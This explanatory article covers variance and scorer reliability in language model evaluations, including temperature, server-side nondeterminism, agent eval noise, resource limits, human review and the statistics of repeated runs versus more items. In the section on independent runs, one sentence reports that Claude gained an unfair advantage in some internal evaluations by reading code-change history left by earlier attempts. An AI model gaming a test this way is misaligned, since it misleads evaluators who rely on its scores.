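# Repeated runs and human review in language model evaluation: variance and scorer reliability

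## What an evaluation score is and how it can be wrong

A language model evaluation is a test in which an evaluator gives a model a set of questions or tasks, marks each response, and reports a summary of the marks, usually the percentage correct. Developers use these percentages to compare models, and businesses and governments consult them when deciding whether to adopt a model. A model that scores 60 out of 100 might have scored 55 or 66 if the evaluator had asked the same questions an hour later. The program that marked the responses may also have failed some correct answers. Running the test again helps with the variation between runs, but it does not correct marking errors.

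### From prompt to average

An item is a single question or task in an evaluation. For example, *Standard Scorers*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI) evaluation software, Inspect, includes the question "What is the capital of France?", which the software stores with the target answer "Paris". An evaluation may have a few dozen items or many thousands.

The software sends the question to the model as a prompt. The model builds its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, then picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token. At higher temperatures it picks less probable tokens more often, so it may respond "Paris" one time and "Paris is the capital of France" another.

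Setting temperature to 0 does not guarantee identical responses. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science attributes some variation to the way providers serve their models (*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026). Evaluators also cannot always choose the temperature. Several Anthropic models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, return an error if a request sets temperature to anything but its default (*Claude Platform release notes*, 2026).

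A run is one complete attempt by the model at an item. The word can also mean one pass through the whole evaluation, in which the model attempts every item once.

The scorer is whatever turns a response into a mark. For the Paris item, it is a text-matching rule that checks whether the response ends with the target. For code, it is usually a test suite, a set of small programs that check whether the code does its job. When a good answer could take many forms, evaluators often use a judge model, a second language model that reads the response alongside marking guidance and returns a verdict. A person can also score responses. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes the trade-offs. Rules and test suites are fast, cheap and reproducible, but brittle when a valid answer takes an unexpected form. Judge models handle free text better, but their verdicts can vary and need checking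 against people's. Human scoring is the standard for checking the other methods, but it is slow and expensive.

The mark is usually 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, and the score is the average of the marks. The evaluator must decide how to treat items that have no mark. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four items: one correct answer, one incorrect answer, one case where the scoring code crashed, and one where the judge model's output contained no readable verdict. If the evaluator has set Inspect to continue after errors, it reports an accuracy of 50%, because it averages only the two items with a verdict. A reader who sees only the 50% cannot tell that half the items were left out.

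(The vocabulary varies from one publisher to another. Anthropic writes of tasks, trials and graders; Inspect's documentation has samples, epochs and scorers.)

### Two things a score can estimate

Suppose an evaluator asked the Paris question thousands of times and the model got it right in 97% of runs. The model's success probability on that item would be about 97%, but a single run gives only a 1 or a 0. Likewise, the score from one run of a whole evaluation is an estimate of the model's average success probability across the items, which the evaluator never observes directly.

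In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of accuracy, which average over different sets of items. Benchmark accuracy is performance on exactly the items in the evaluation, and generalized accuracy is performance on all the potential items similar to those. A company with a fixed list of 100 customer questions, all of which the model must handle, needs benchmark accuracy. Anyone who treats the result of a 100-item algebra test as evidence about algebra problems of that kind needs generalized accuracy, as do most readers of published scores.

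*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) defines the wider target in the usual way, by treating the items as a random draw from an infinite, unseen population of questions. Which items end up in the evaluation is then partly luck. Suppose a model would solve 60% of the whole population, but its average success probability on the 100 items drawn is 63% because they happen to suit it. With a flawless scorer, endless reruns of those items would bring the average score to 63%. That figure is exactly right for the 100 items but three points too high for the population, and revealing the error would take more items rather than more reruns.

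This is why the margin of error should be wider for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work by Keller and colleagues, notes that two models can therefore differ by more than chance would explain on a particular set of questions, even when the evidence is too weak to conclude that they differ on questions of that kind in general.

A claim such as "this model reasons well" is broader than either target because it also covers differently worded questions, other task formats and real use. According to *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, justifying such a claim is a separate problem that comes before the statistical ones, and larger sets of items and narrower margins of error do not help solve it.

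### Random error and bias

In this example, a model takes an evaluation of 100 items. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume it has the same 60% chance of solving each item, so its benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy are both 60%. We also assume for now that the scorer makes no mistakes.

One run might give 57% and the next 64%. Variance measures this spread as the average squared distance from the mean. For a single mark of 1 or 0 with a 60% chance of being 1, the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Averaging 100 independent marks divides the variance by 100, to 0.0024. The square root of this, 0.049 or 4.9 percentage points, is the standard error of the score, which is the typical distance, due to chance, between the score and the value it estimates.

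A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. The common 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, so a score of 60% on 100 items has an interval from 50.4% to 69.6%. The 95% means that if evaluators repeated the whole exercise many times and built an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of the intervals should contain the true value. The formula relies on an approximation that works well with thousands of items. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues against using it below a few hundred, where it tends to understate the uncertainty, so the interval in this example may be too narrow.

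A worse scorer might wrongly fail one correct answer in ten and correctly fail every incorrect one. The model still solves 60% of the items, but its long-run average score is about 54%, because only nine tenths of its correct answers are marked correct (0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54). The table gives the 95% interval under each scorer for a score equal to its long-run average.

| Runs of all 100 items | Perfect scorer | Scorer that fails one correct answer in ten |
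|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.4% to 69.6% | 44.2% to 63.8% |
| 10 | 57.0% to 63.0% | 50.9% to 57.1% |
| 100 | 59.0% to 61.0% | 53.0% to 55.0% |

After one run with the faulty scorer, the interval is wide enough to contain the true value of 60%. Ten runs narrow the interval until it excludes that value, which makes the evaluator more confident in a wrong number.

The six-point gap is bias, or systematic error, which pushes a score in one direction and does not average out. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines random error as the component of error that varies unpredictably over repeated measurements, and systematic error as what remains after subtracting random error. The scorer's mistakes are a bias because they all lower the score, even if chance determines which correct answers it marks wrong.

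Adding six points to every score would not correct the error, because the same scorer would lower the score of a model that truly solves 90% by nine points and that of a model that solves 20% by only two. A small gap between the score and the true rate does not prove that the scorer is good, either. If this scorer also passed one incorrect answer in ten, the score would be 58%, which is closer to the true rate, but the scorer would mismark ten responses in every hundred instead of six.

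Real items differ in difficulty, unlike those in the example, so the spread in marks has two parts. Run-to-run variance is the variation in an item's mark when the same model attempts it again, and between-item variance is the variation in the model's success probability from one item to another. Repeated runs reduce only the run-to-run part, so the gains from repetition are smaller for generalized accuracy than the table suggests.

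Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to get rid of run-to-run variance, unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that temperature. For example, a model might answer a true-or-false question with a single token and get it right in 60% of runs. At temperature 0 it would take the more probable token every time and always be right. On a hundred such questions it would score 100%, with hardly any variation from run to run, but that score would not measure how often the model succeeds at its ordinary setting.

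### Responses that cause trouble

A scorer's mark and a human reader's opinion can differ for several reasons, and people often call all of them "grading errors".

Some responses are hard to parse. For example, a prompt may tell the model to finish with "ANSWER:" and a letter, but the model works through the problem and ends with "which leaves the second option". A rule that searches for the required pattern finds nothing, so Inspect's pattern-based scorers mark the response incorrect. That mark is fair if another program has to read the letter, because ignoring the format is then a real failure. If the evaluator wants to know whether the model can solve the problem, a score of 0 is misleading, and a clearer instruction or a more forgiving extraction rule would fix it. When a judge model's output is unreadable, Inspect instead leaves the item unscored, because the judge failed rather than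 the model under test.

A scorer can also give the wrong mark to a clear response, one that anyone who knows the subject could mark correctly. A better scorer would avoid these errors. Anthropic gives the example of a scorer that expected "96.124991…" and penalised "96.12". In the Paris item, a rule that requires the target at the end of the response would fail "Paris is the capital of France", while a looser rule that accepts the target anywhere would pass "Not Paris but Lyon".

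A response is ambiguous when careful reviewers who know the marking rule could defensibly label it differently, and it may then have no single correct label. Suppose an item tests whether a model declines to explain how to pick a lock, and the rule is "pass if the model declines". The model says that it cannot give instructions, then describes how the pins inside a lock work and why worn ones give way. One careful reviewer passes the response because the model declined, while another fails it because much of the explanation is there. Such disagreements usually arise because whoever wrote the rule did not foresee the case. To catch this in advance, Anthropic recommends writing tasks on which two experts in the subject, working independently, would reach the same verdict. Where they would not, the evaluator can sharpen the rule or record the disagreement, but a more accurate scorer will not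 help, since it is unclear what accuracy would mean.

### Repetition and human review

One of evaluators' two main remedies is repetition, which means running each item several times and averaging the marks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends it both to reduce uncertainty and to find out how much a model's responses vary. Repetition reduces random error from run to run, including some of the error from a judge model that passes a response on one reading and fails it on the next. It does not remove a judge's bias towards long answers, because that bias is present in every run.

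Human review can detect bias in a scorer. People label a sample of the responses, and the evaluator compares the scorer's marks with these reference labels, which are treated as correct for the check. When the scorer and reviewers disagree, or reviewers are unsure, someone has to decide the label, which is called adjudication. In the 100-item example, reviewers who examined enough of the truly correct answers would find that the scorer had marked about a tenth of them wrong. A hundred reruns could not reveal this. Reviewers also make mistakes, and a sample of labels has its own standard error, so the check gives only an estimate of the bias.

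The choice of responses to review also matters, and the Network asks for a representative sample. Reviewers often take the shortcut of reading only the responses that the scorer marked wrong, since those look like the ones with a problem. They will then find the correct answers that the scorer rejected but miss the wrong answers that it accepted.

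## Why the same model answers differently from run to run

Some of the variation between runs is deliberate, because the software picks tokens at random. The rest comes from the computers that run the model and, when the model uses tools, from the environment it works in.

### Random choice of tokens

The software draws each token at random, weighted by the model's probabilities for the next token. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at temperature 1. Changing the temperature to T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100%. At temperature 0.5, they become about 78%, 20% and 2%, and at temperature 2, about 47%, 33% and 19%.

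Providers may also exclude very improbable tokens. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes top-p sampling, in which the software chooses only from the most probable tokens, up to a combined probability threshold, typically 99% or 99.9%.

The model computes the probabilities for each token from all the text before it, including the tokens the software has already picked. One different pick therefore changes the probabilities for every later token, so two responses that differ by a single word early on can end with different answers.

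Evaluators have no standard temperature. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared four public programs that can run GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. Two default to a temperature of 0.5, one to 1, and one to 0 for models reached over the internet.

The draws come from a random number generator, which an evaluator can sometimes start from a fixed number, called a seed. The same seed gives the same sequence of draws, so it should give the same response. The response may still differ, for the same reason that it can differ at temperature 0.

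### Why temperature 0 still varies

At temperature 0 the software makes no random draw, so the variation must come from the probabilities themselves, and it starts with rounding. Computers store a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token, often in a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits, so the order of addition affects the result.

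A common explanation for the changing order is that a graphics processor (GPU) does many additions at once, and its cores finish in an unpredictable order (Yuan, Li and colleagues, *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, 2025). *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), an article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, argues that this is not what happens when language models generate text. A GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives exactly the same result every time.

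According to the article, the main cause is the number of other requests on the server. A server processes requests that arrive at about the same time together in a batch. In a large batch, each core can do all the additions for one request. In a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each request's additions among several cores and then combines the subtotals. This different grouping changes the rounding. No text passes from one request to another, and the server would give the same output again for the same batch. But users cannot see or control how busy the server is, so the variation looks random to them.

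To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at temperature 0. It got 80 different responses, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical until the 103rd token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Most of the 80 versions came from later differences among the 992.

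Such small rounding differences change the output only when two tokens are almost equally probable. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the model output "have" instead.

When the text of a response changes between runs, the final answer often stays the same. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave a model 1,319 school maths problems at temperature 0 under three levels of server load. The text changed on 790 problems, but the final answer changed on only 33, and accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%.

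Longer reasoning and smaller tests make scores vary more. Yuan and colleagues ran a small reasoning model at temperature 0 on 12 hardware setups that differed in GPU type, GPU count and batch size. On 30 competition maths problems, where one changed answer moves the score by 3.3 percentage points, the model's scores had a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of about 9 points. On a test of 500 maths problems, the standard deviation was about 1 point.

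Rounding also explains why a fixed seed may not reproduce the same output at higher temperatures. A small change in a token's probability can make the same random draw select a different token. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that these changes are negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

### What identical output costs

Engineers can remove this variation by making the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab did so, all 1,000 Feynman responses were identical, but the software ran more slowly. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 short responses took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one. The slowdown can also affect other users. In an experiment in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed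 repeatable output cut the speed of the whole batch of 11 requests by 56%.

By November 2026, newer methods had sharply reduced the slowdown from making runs repeatable. Xin and colleagues found that the built-in repeatable modes of two widely used server programs took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings, while their own method took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. *BlockLock* (2026) reports an overhead of 5.4% to 6.9% for keeping the batch shape constant instead of changing the arithmetic.

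Only the server's operator can apply these fixes, so an evaluator who uses a model over the internet depends on the provider. Repeatable output helps people find bugs and check each other's results, but it does not make a score more accurate. If a model's answer to an item depends on rounding, a repeatable setup gives the same answer every time, but that answer may not be the most typical one.

### How small differences grow in agents

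An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line and reading the results before it continues. A scaffold is the program that gives the model its tools and passes back the results. Each result becomes part of the text the model works from, so an early difference between runs can change which files the model reads, and then what it does.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the effect on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent must resolve a reported issue in real software and a test suite checks the result. They tested three models with two scaffolds at two temperatures, 0 and the one each model's developer recommends. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total. The table gives the average score and standard deviation across the ten runs.

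| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

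The gap between the best and worst of the ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. Qwen3-32B with R2E-Gym, for example, scored from 21.4% to 26.4% at its recommended temperature. Someone who ran the evaluation once could have reported any of those scores. The standard deviation measures this variation better than the gap does, because the gap tends to widen with more runs. With ten runs, the best and worst are typically about three standard deviations apart, which matches these results.

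Setting the temperature to 0 increased the spread of scores for four of the six pairs of model and scaffold and reduced it for none. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so this is weak evidence that temperature 0 makes scores less stable, but good evidence that it does not make them much more stable. Temperature 0 also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points with one scaffold and 15 with the other.

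Pairs of DeepSWE-preview runs with nano-agent first differed at a median position of token 5 at the recommended temperature and token 56 at temperature 0. Both positions fall within about the first 1% of a full attempt's text.

In one task, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to the Paginator class in Django, a web framework. Two runs at temperature 0 were identical for the first 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed.

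However, most early differences do not change the result. Based on the figures that Bjarnason and colleagues give for Devstral-2 with nano-agent, five attempts at the same task would all succeed on about 49% of tasks and all fail on about 24%. The attempts would therefore differ in their steps but get the same result on nearly three quarters of the tasks, and the variation in the score comes from the remaining quarter.

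### Memory limits and other test conditions

An agent's tools run on a computer that the evaluator provides, and that computer's limits affect the score. Anthropic noticed this when its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, did not match the public leaderboard. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes the experiment that followed.

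The evaluation runs each attempt in a container, an isolated environment with its own share of memory and processing power. The benchmark recommends how much of each to allow for each task. Anthropic's system had treated those amounts as strict maximums, so a brief spike in memory use could shut down the container and end the attempt. The company then ran the same Claude model on the same tasks under six settings, from the strict maximums to no limit.

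As the limits loosened, the share of attempts that failed because of infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%, and the score rose by 6 points. Raising the limit to three times the recommended amount cut the errors to 2.1% but barely changed the score, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the score rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6 points. The extra memory let the agent use methods that had been impossible before. On one statistics task, for example, some models begin by installing many data-analysis packages. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory before they have written any of the solution.

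Repeated runs average out only some of the effect of resource limits. Whether a brief spike in resource use ends a particular attempt is partly luck, which evens out over many runs, but the limit itself is the same in every run. A hundred runs under the strict limit would give a precise estimate of the score under that limit, which is still 6 points below the score with no limit. Both scores are valid, since the strict limit favors solutions that use few resources and having no limit favors solutions that make good use of plentiful ones. If one model is tested under tight limits and another under loose ones, the difference in their scores can't be attributed to the models alone.

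How much memory affects the score depends on the tasks. When Anthropic varied the memory on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each, five times the baseline memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

Other conditions can shift every run in the same way. Epoch AI ran several open-weight models on GPQA-Diamond through different companies' servers, averaging four runs for each, and the scores depended on the company. Some servers rejected requests because of rate limits, and others cut responses short. In one case, the service that relayed the requests did not pass on the correct setting for how much the model should reason, so the model performed the same at all three levels. Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers in this experiment, though it normally resolves such errors before publishing a score. The scaffold can matter even more. On SWE-bench Verified, changing it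 moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%.

### What counts as an independent run

Averaging works best when runs are independent. Two runs of an item are independent if, once we know the model's success probability on that item, knowing the result of one run doesn't help us predict the other. Runs affected by the same random factor are not independent, and ten of them contain less information than ten independent runs.

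Attempts are not independent when files left by one affect the next. Anthropic recommends starting each attempt in a clean environment, because leftover files or a shortage of memory can make several attempts fail together. Leftover files can also raise scores. In some internal evaluations, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the saved history of code changes from earlier attempts.

Repeated runs can also give nearly identical answers. If an evaluator uses the same seed every time, the software makes the same random draws. At temperature 0, ten copies of a prompt processed in one batch may get identical answers because the batch size is the same for all ten. The same prompt might get a different answer the next day if the server is busier and the batch size changes.

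Scores on agent tasks can also vary with the time of day, probably because the service slows down when traffic is heavy. Anthropic has noticed this pattern but has not measured the effect.

Faults can be temporary too. In August 2025 a bug began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, which gave worse responses. According to Anthropic's postmortem, it affected about 0.8% of requests at first, but 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. Users whose requests went to the wrong server were also likely to have follow-up requests sent there. An evaluator who made all ten runs in that hour would have had the same problem in each, so close agreement between the runs would not have shown that the score was right.

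Suppose that scores vary from run to run within a day with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and that each day's conditions shift all of that day's scores up or down together, with a standard deviation of 1 point. An evaluator who makes ten runs in one day and treats them as independent would calculate a standard error of 1.5 / √10, or about 0.5 points. Because all ten runs share the same daily shift, the true standard error is √(1² + 1.5²/10), or about 1.1 points. Spreading the ten runs over ten days averages out the daily shifts as well, which reduces the standard error to √((1² + 1.5²)/10), or about 0.6 points, without adding any runs.

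Anthropic suggests running coding evaluations at several times of day and on several days. This averages out only the conditions that change over that period, so a memory limit that stays in place all week still affects every run that week. If the runs extend over several weeks, the provider may fix or break something, and the average then mixes results from effectively different systems. Recording the date and setup of each run lets the evaluator check for such a change before combining the scores.

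## How much averaging repeated runs reduces the uncertainty

Averaging repeated runs removes only part of the uncertainty in a score, even when the runs are fully independent. How much it removes depends on whether the evaluator wants to know how the model performs on the items in the evaluation or on all items like them, and on how many items the model passes in some runs and fails in others.

### Splitting the variance in two

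Suppose a model has success probability p on an item. Its score on a single run, 1 or 0, has variance p × (1 − p), and averaging K independent runs divides that variance by K. The run-to-run variance, W, is the average of p × (1 − p) over all items. The between-item variance, B, is the variance of p across items.

If chance decides which item enters the evaluation, that item's average mark over K runs has variance B + W/K. A score averages n such items, which divides the variance by n:

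variance of the score = (B + W/K) / n

This is the formula for generalized accuracy, and Miller obtains it from a standard result called the law of total variance. For benchmark accuracy the items are fixed, so luck in choosing them plays no part and the variance is only W / (nK). Extra runs shrink the W term, while extra items shrink both terms. (If a judge model's verdicts vary from one reading to the next, that variation adds to W.)

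For marks of 1 or 0, B and W add up to m × (1 − m), where m is the model's average success probability. The standard error of a single run, as an estimate of generalized accuracy, therefore depends only on m and the number of items. For example, one model might have a 60% chance of solving each item, while another always solves 60% of the items in the population and never solves the rest. With 100 items and one run, both scores have a standard error of 4.9 points. Ten runs reduce the first model's standard error to 1.5 points and leave the second model's at 4.9, but an evaluator can't tell from a single run which kind of model they are testing.

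### Evenly spread difficulty

Real models usually fall between those extremes. Miller considers a case in which the success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, which makes B 1/12 and W 1/6. The table applies his formula to 100 items.

| Runs per item | Variance compared with one run | Standard error, generalized accuracy | Standard error, benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 5.0 points | 4.1 points |
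| 2 | 67% | 4.1 points | 2.9 points |
| 4 | 50% | 3.5 points | 2.0 points |
| 6 | 44% | 3.3 points | 1.7 points |
| Unlimited | 33% | 2.9 points | 0 |

For generalized accuracy, averaging two runs instead of one cuts the variance by a third, four runs by a half and six runs by five ninths. No number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it falls more slowly, and even unlimited runs would make the confidence interval only 42% narrower.

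Adding new items reduces the standard error more than repeating runs on the same items. One run of 200 items gives the same standard error as four runs of 100 items, with half as many responses. One run of 300 items matches the standard error of unlimited runs of 100 items.

Miller advises adding runs until W/K is much smaller than B, since further runs then make little difference. In this example W is twice B, so the ratio of W/K to B is 2/K, which ten runs would reduce to 0.2.

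### A measured case

Assuming that difficulty is evenly spread can make repetition look more useful than it is. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured both parts of the variance in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, using recent programming problems from the website LeetCode. They gave 16 models 99 problems, with two versions of the prompt, and ran each version five times, mostly at a temperature of 0.3. LeetCode's own test system marked the 15,840 programs.

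On average, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Repeating runs can improve the estimate only on the other 20%, so the within-problem variance (W) was small compared with the between-problem variance (B).

Zhou and colleagues summarise this with a ceiling, the largest factor by which unlimited runs could reduce the variance:

ceiling = 1 + W/B

In Miller's example, the ceiling is 3. Across the 14 models whose settings were consistent enough to compare, the median ceiling was 1.34. Unlimited runs would narrow the median model's interval by 1 − 1/√1.34, or 14%, and narrow the interval of the model with the highest ceiling by 23%. The standard errors below are for generalized accuracy and are calculated from the variances reported for three of the models.

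| Model | Ceiling | 1 run | 5 runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.71 | 3.9 points | 3.2 points | 3.0 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.29 | 5.0 points | 4.5 points | 4.4 points |
| Qwen-Turbo | 1.05 | 4.8 points | 4.7 points | 4.7 points |

The ceilings hardly changed between the two prompts, but they would probably be higher at a higher temperature, where models vary more. They may also be slightly too high as a measure of the models' own variation. About 7% of the runs failed because the program exceeded the time limit, and LeetCode's timing can differ between two submissions of identical code, which adds to W even though the model didn't cause the difference.

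### Why advice on repetition conflicts

Bjarnason and colleagues, whose study of 60,000 attempts at software tasks was described in the previous section, urge evaluators to run agents several times. Zhou and colleagues conclude that repetition adds little precision. These positions are compatible because the value of repetition depends on what evaluators want to estimate and on the test items.

How much averaging repeated runs helps depends mostly on whether the goal is to estimate benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. For GPT-4.1 on the 99 LeetCode problems, going from one run to five narrows the 95% interval for benchmark accuracy from about 9 points wide to about 4, but narrows the interval for generalized accuracy only from about 19 points to 18. Repeating runs is therefore worthwhile for benchmark accuracy, but estimating generalized accuracy much more precisely requires more problems.

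An item that the model solves with probability p adds p × (1 − p) to the run-to-run variance. An item it solves half the time adds 0.25, one it solves 90% of the time adds 0.09, and one it solves 99% of the time adds only about 0.01. Repeated runs are therefore most useful when many items are moderately difficult for the model being tested.

Agent tasks seem to include more items that a model passes in some runs and fails in others. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' experiments, DeepSWE-preview scored 34.4% on 500 tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The total single-run variance is 0.344 × 0.656 / 500, or about 0.00045. Run-to-run variance is 0.015², or about 0.00023, which is half the total. Averaging unlimited runs would remove that half and narrow the interval for generalized accuracy by about 29%, twice as much as for the median model on LeetCode.

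This calculation is rough because ten runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. The share of tasks with mixed results gives a second estimate. In five attempts, the agent would solve 52.9% of the tasks at least once and 15.5% every time, so about 37% would have mixed results, compared with 20% on LeetCode. That implies a run-to-run share between 33% and 44%, depending on how the success probabilities are spread. Both estimates are above the 26% for the median LeetCode model.

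Large multiple-choice tests can also have many questions that a model gets right on some runs and wrong on others. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, ran Llama-3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, ten times at temperature 0.3 on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro. Only 5,604 questions, fewer than half, got the same mark every time. This figure is not directly comparable with the LeetCode one, because ten runs have more chances than five to catch a change. With so many questions, the standard error of a single run is already less than half a point, so repeated runs could remove a good share of it and still improve precision only slightly.

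### Paying for runs or for items

If new items are freely available, the best way to estimate generalized accuracy is to run each item once and use as many items as possible. With 500 responses, the standard error in Miller's example would be 2.2 points for 500 items run once and 3.4 points for 100 items run five times.

Good items are rarely free, since someone has to write them, check them and keep them out of models' training data. Suppose each item costs c_item to produce and each run of it costs c_run. A fixed budget then pays for budget / (c_item + K × c_run) items. Putting that number into the variance formula in place of n and finding the K that gives the smallest variance leads to Zhou and colleagues' result:

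best K = √( (W / B) × (c_item / c_run) )

For their median model, W/B is 0.34. If an item costs $50 and a run costs 50 cents, the best number of runs is √(0.34 × 100), or about six. If an agent task costs $200 to build and $20 to run, the best number is √(0.34 × 10), or about two.

The exact number of runs per problem matters little. Zhou and colleagues calculate that their five runs per problem would be the best choice if a problem cost about 70 to 90 times as much as a run. Using five runs would make the interval only 1.3% wider than the best choice would if problems cost ten times more than that, and 9% wider if they cost a tenth as much.

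They also point out that W and B can't be separated with one run, which is another reason to run each item at least twice. Two or three runs of a sample of the items give a rough estimate of how much further repetition could help. When they estimated the ceiling from two or three runs on half the problems and checked it against the other half, the typical error was 0.18 to 0.27, which is large when the median ceiling is only 0.34 above 1.

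### Why five runs do not make five times as many items

Five runs of 99 problems produce 495 marks, but putting 495 into the usual formula for the standard error gives a pooled interval that is wrong for both targets.

GPT-4.1 scored 59.6% on Zhou and colleagues' problems, with a pooled 95% interval 8.6 points wide. The correct interval was 18.2 points wide for generalized accuracy (on new problems) and 4.1 for benchmark accuracy (on the fixed set). Across the 14 models, the pooled interval was typically about half the correct width for new problems and twice the correct width for the fixed set.

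It is too narrow for new problems because the five runs of a problem share the same success probability. Even runs that are independent in the sense defined earlier therefore resemble each other. The intraclass correlation measures the resemblance as the between-item share of the total variance:

intraclass correlation = B / (B + W)

It is 0 if every item has the same success probability and 1 if every item gets the same mark in every run. It equals 1 divided by the ceiling, so when it is high, repeated runs can reduce the uncertainty only a little. The median in Zhou and colleagues' data was 0.74.

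Survey statisticians use the intraclass correlation to calculate the design effect, the factor by which pooling understates the variance. With K runs per item, the design effect is 1 + (K − 1) × the intraclass correlation. For five runs and a correlation of 0.74, it is about 4, so the 495 marks carry as much information about new problems as about 124 independent marks. The square root of 4 is 2, which matches the factor by which pooling makes the interval too narrow.

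For the fixed set of problems, the pooled interval is too wide because it treats differences in difficulty between problems as chance variation, even though they are the same in every run.

For generalized accuracy, the evaluator averages the runs of each item, then computes the standard error from the spread of those n averages, as Miller recommends. For benchmark accuracy, the evaluator estimates W by averaging q × (1 − q) × K / (K − 1) over the items, where q is the share of an item's K runs that passed and the factor K / (K − 1) corrects for the small number of runs. Dividing W by nK gives the variance of the score.

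Ignoring which runs come from the same problem can change what a ranking appears to show. Zhou and colleagues compared models with a method that accounts for this grouping and found no statistically significant difference, at the 95% level, in 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs of models on their leaderboard.

### Items that share a source

Items can resemble each other for the same reason that runs do. A reading test may have 16 questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get most of them wrong. A group of related items is called a cluster. The formula for the standard error assumes that each item is a separate draw, so it understates the uncertainty when items come in clusters.

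Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, a method from the social sciences. It begins with the ordinary variance of the score and adds a term for each pair of items in the same cluster:

clustered variance = ordinary variance + (1/n²) × the sum, over all ordered pairs of different items in the same cluster, of (first item's mark − score) × (second item's mark − score)

If two items in the same cluster both score above the average or both below it, the product of their deviations from the average is positive and increases the variance. If scores within clusters are unrelated, these products tend to cancel out, leaving the ordinary standard error. If every item in a cluster always gets the same score, the cluster counts as a single item.

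Miller calculated clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, about three times the ordinary one of 0.44. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, the figures were 1.62 and 0.86. On RACE-H, another reading test, they were 0.51 and 0.46, so ignoring the clusters would have made little difference.

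The effect of clustering varies as widely in newer tests. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied GSM-Symbolic, which creates many versions of a school maths problem by changing details in a template. Over repeated draws of 100 problems, the standard deviation of scores was 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. In the second case, the ordinary 95% interval was about as wide as in the first and contained the true value only 51% of the time.

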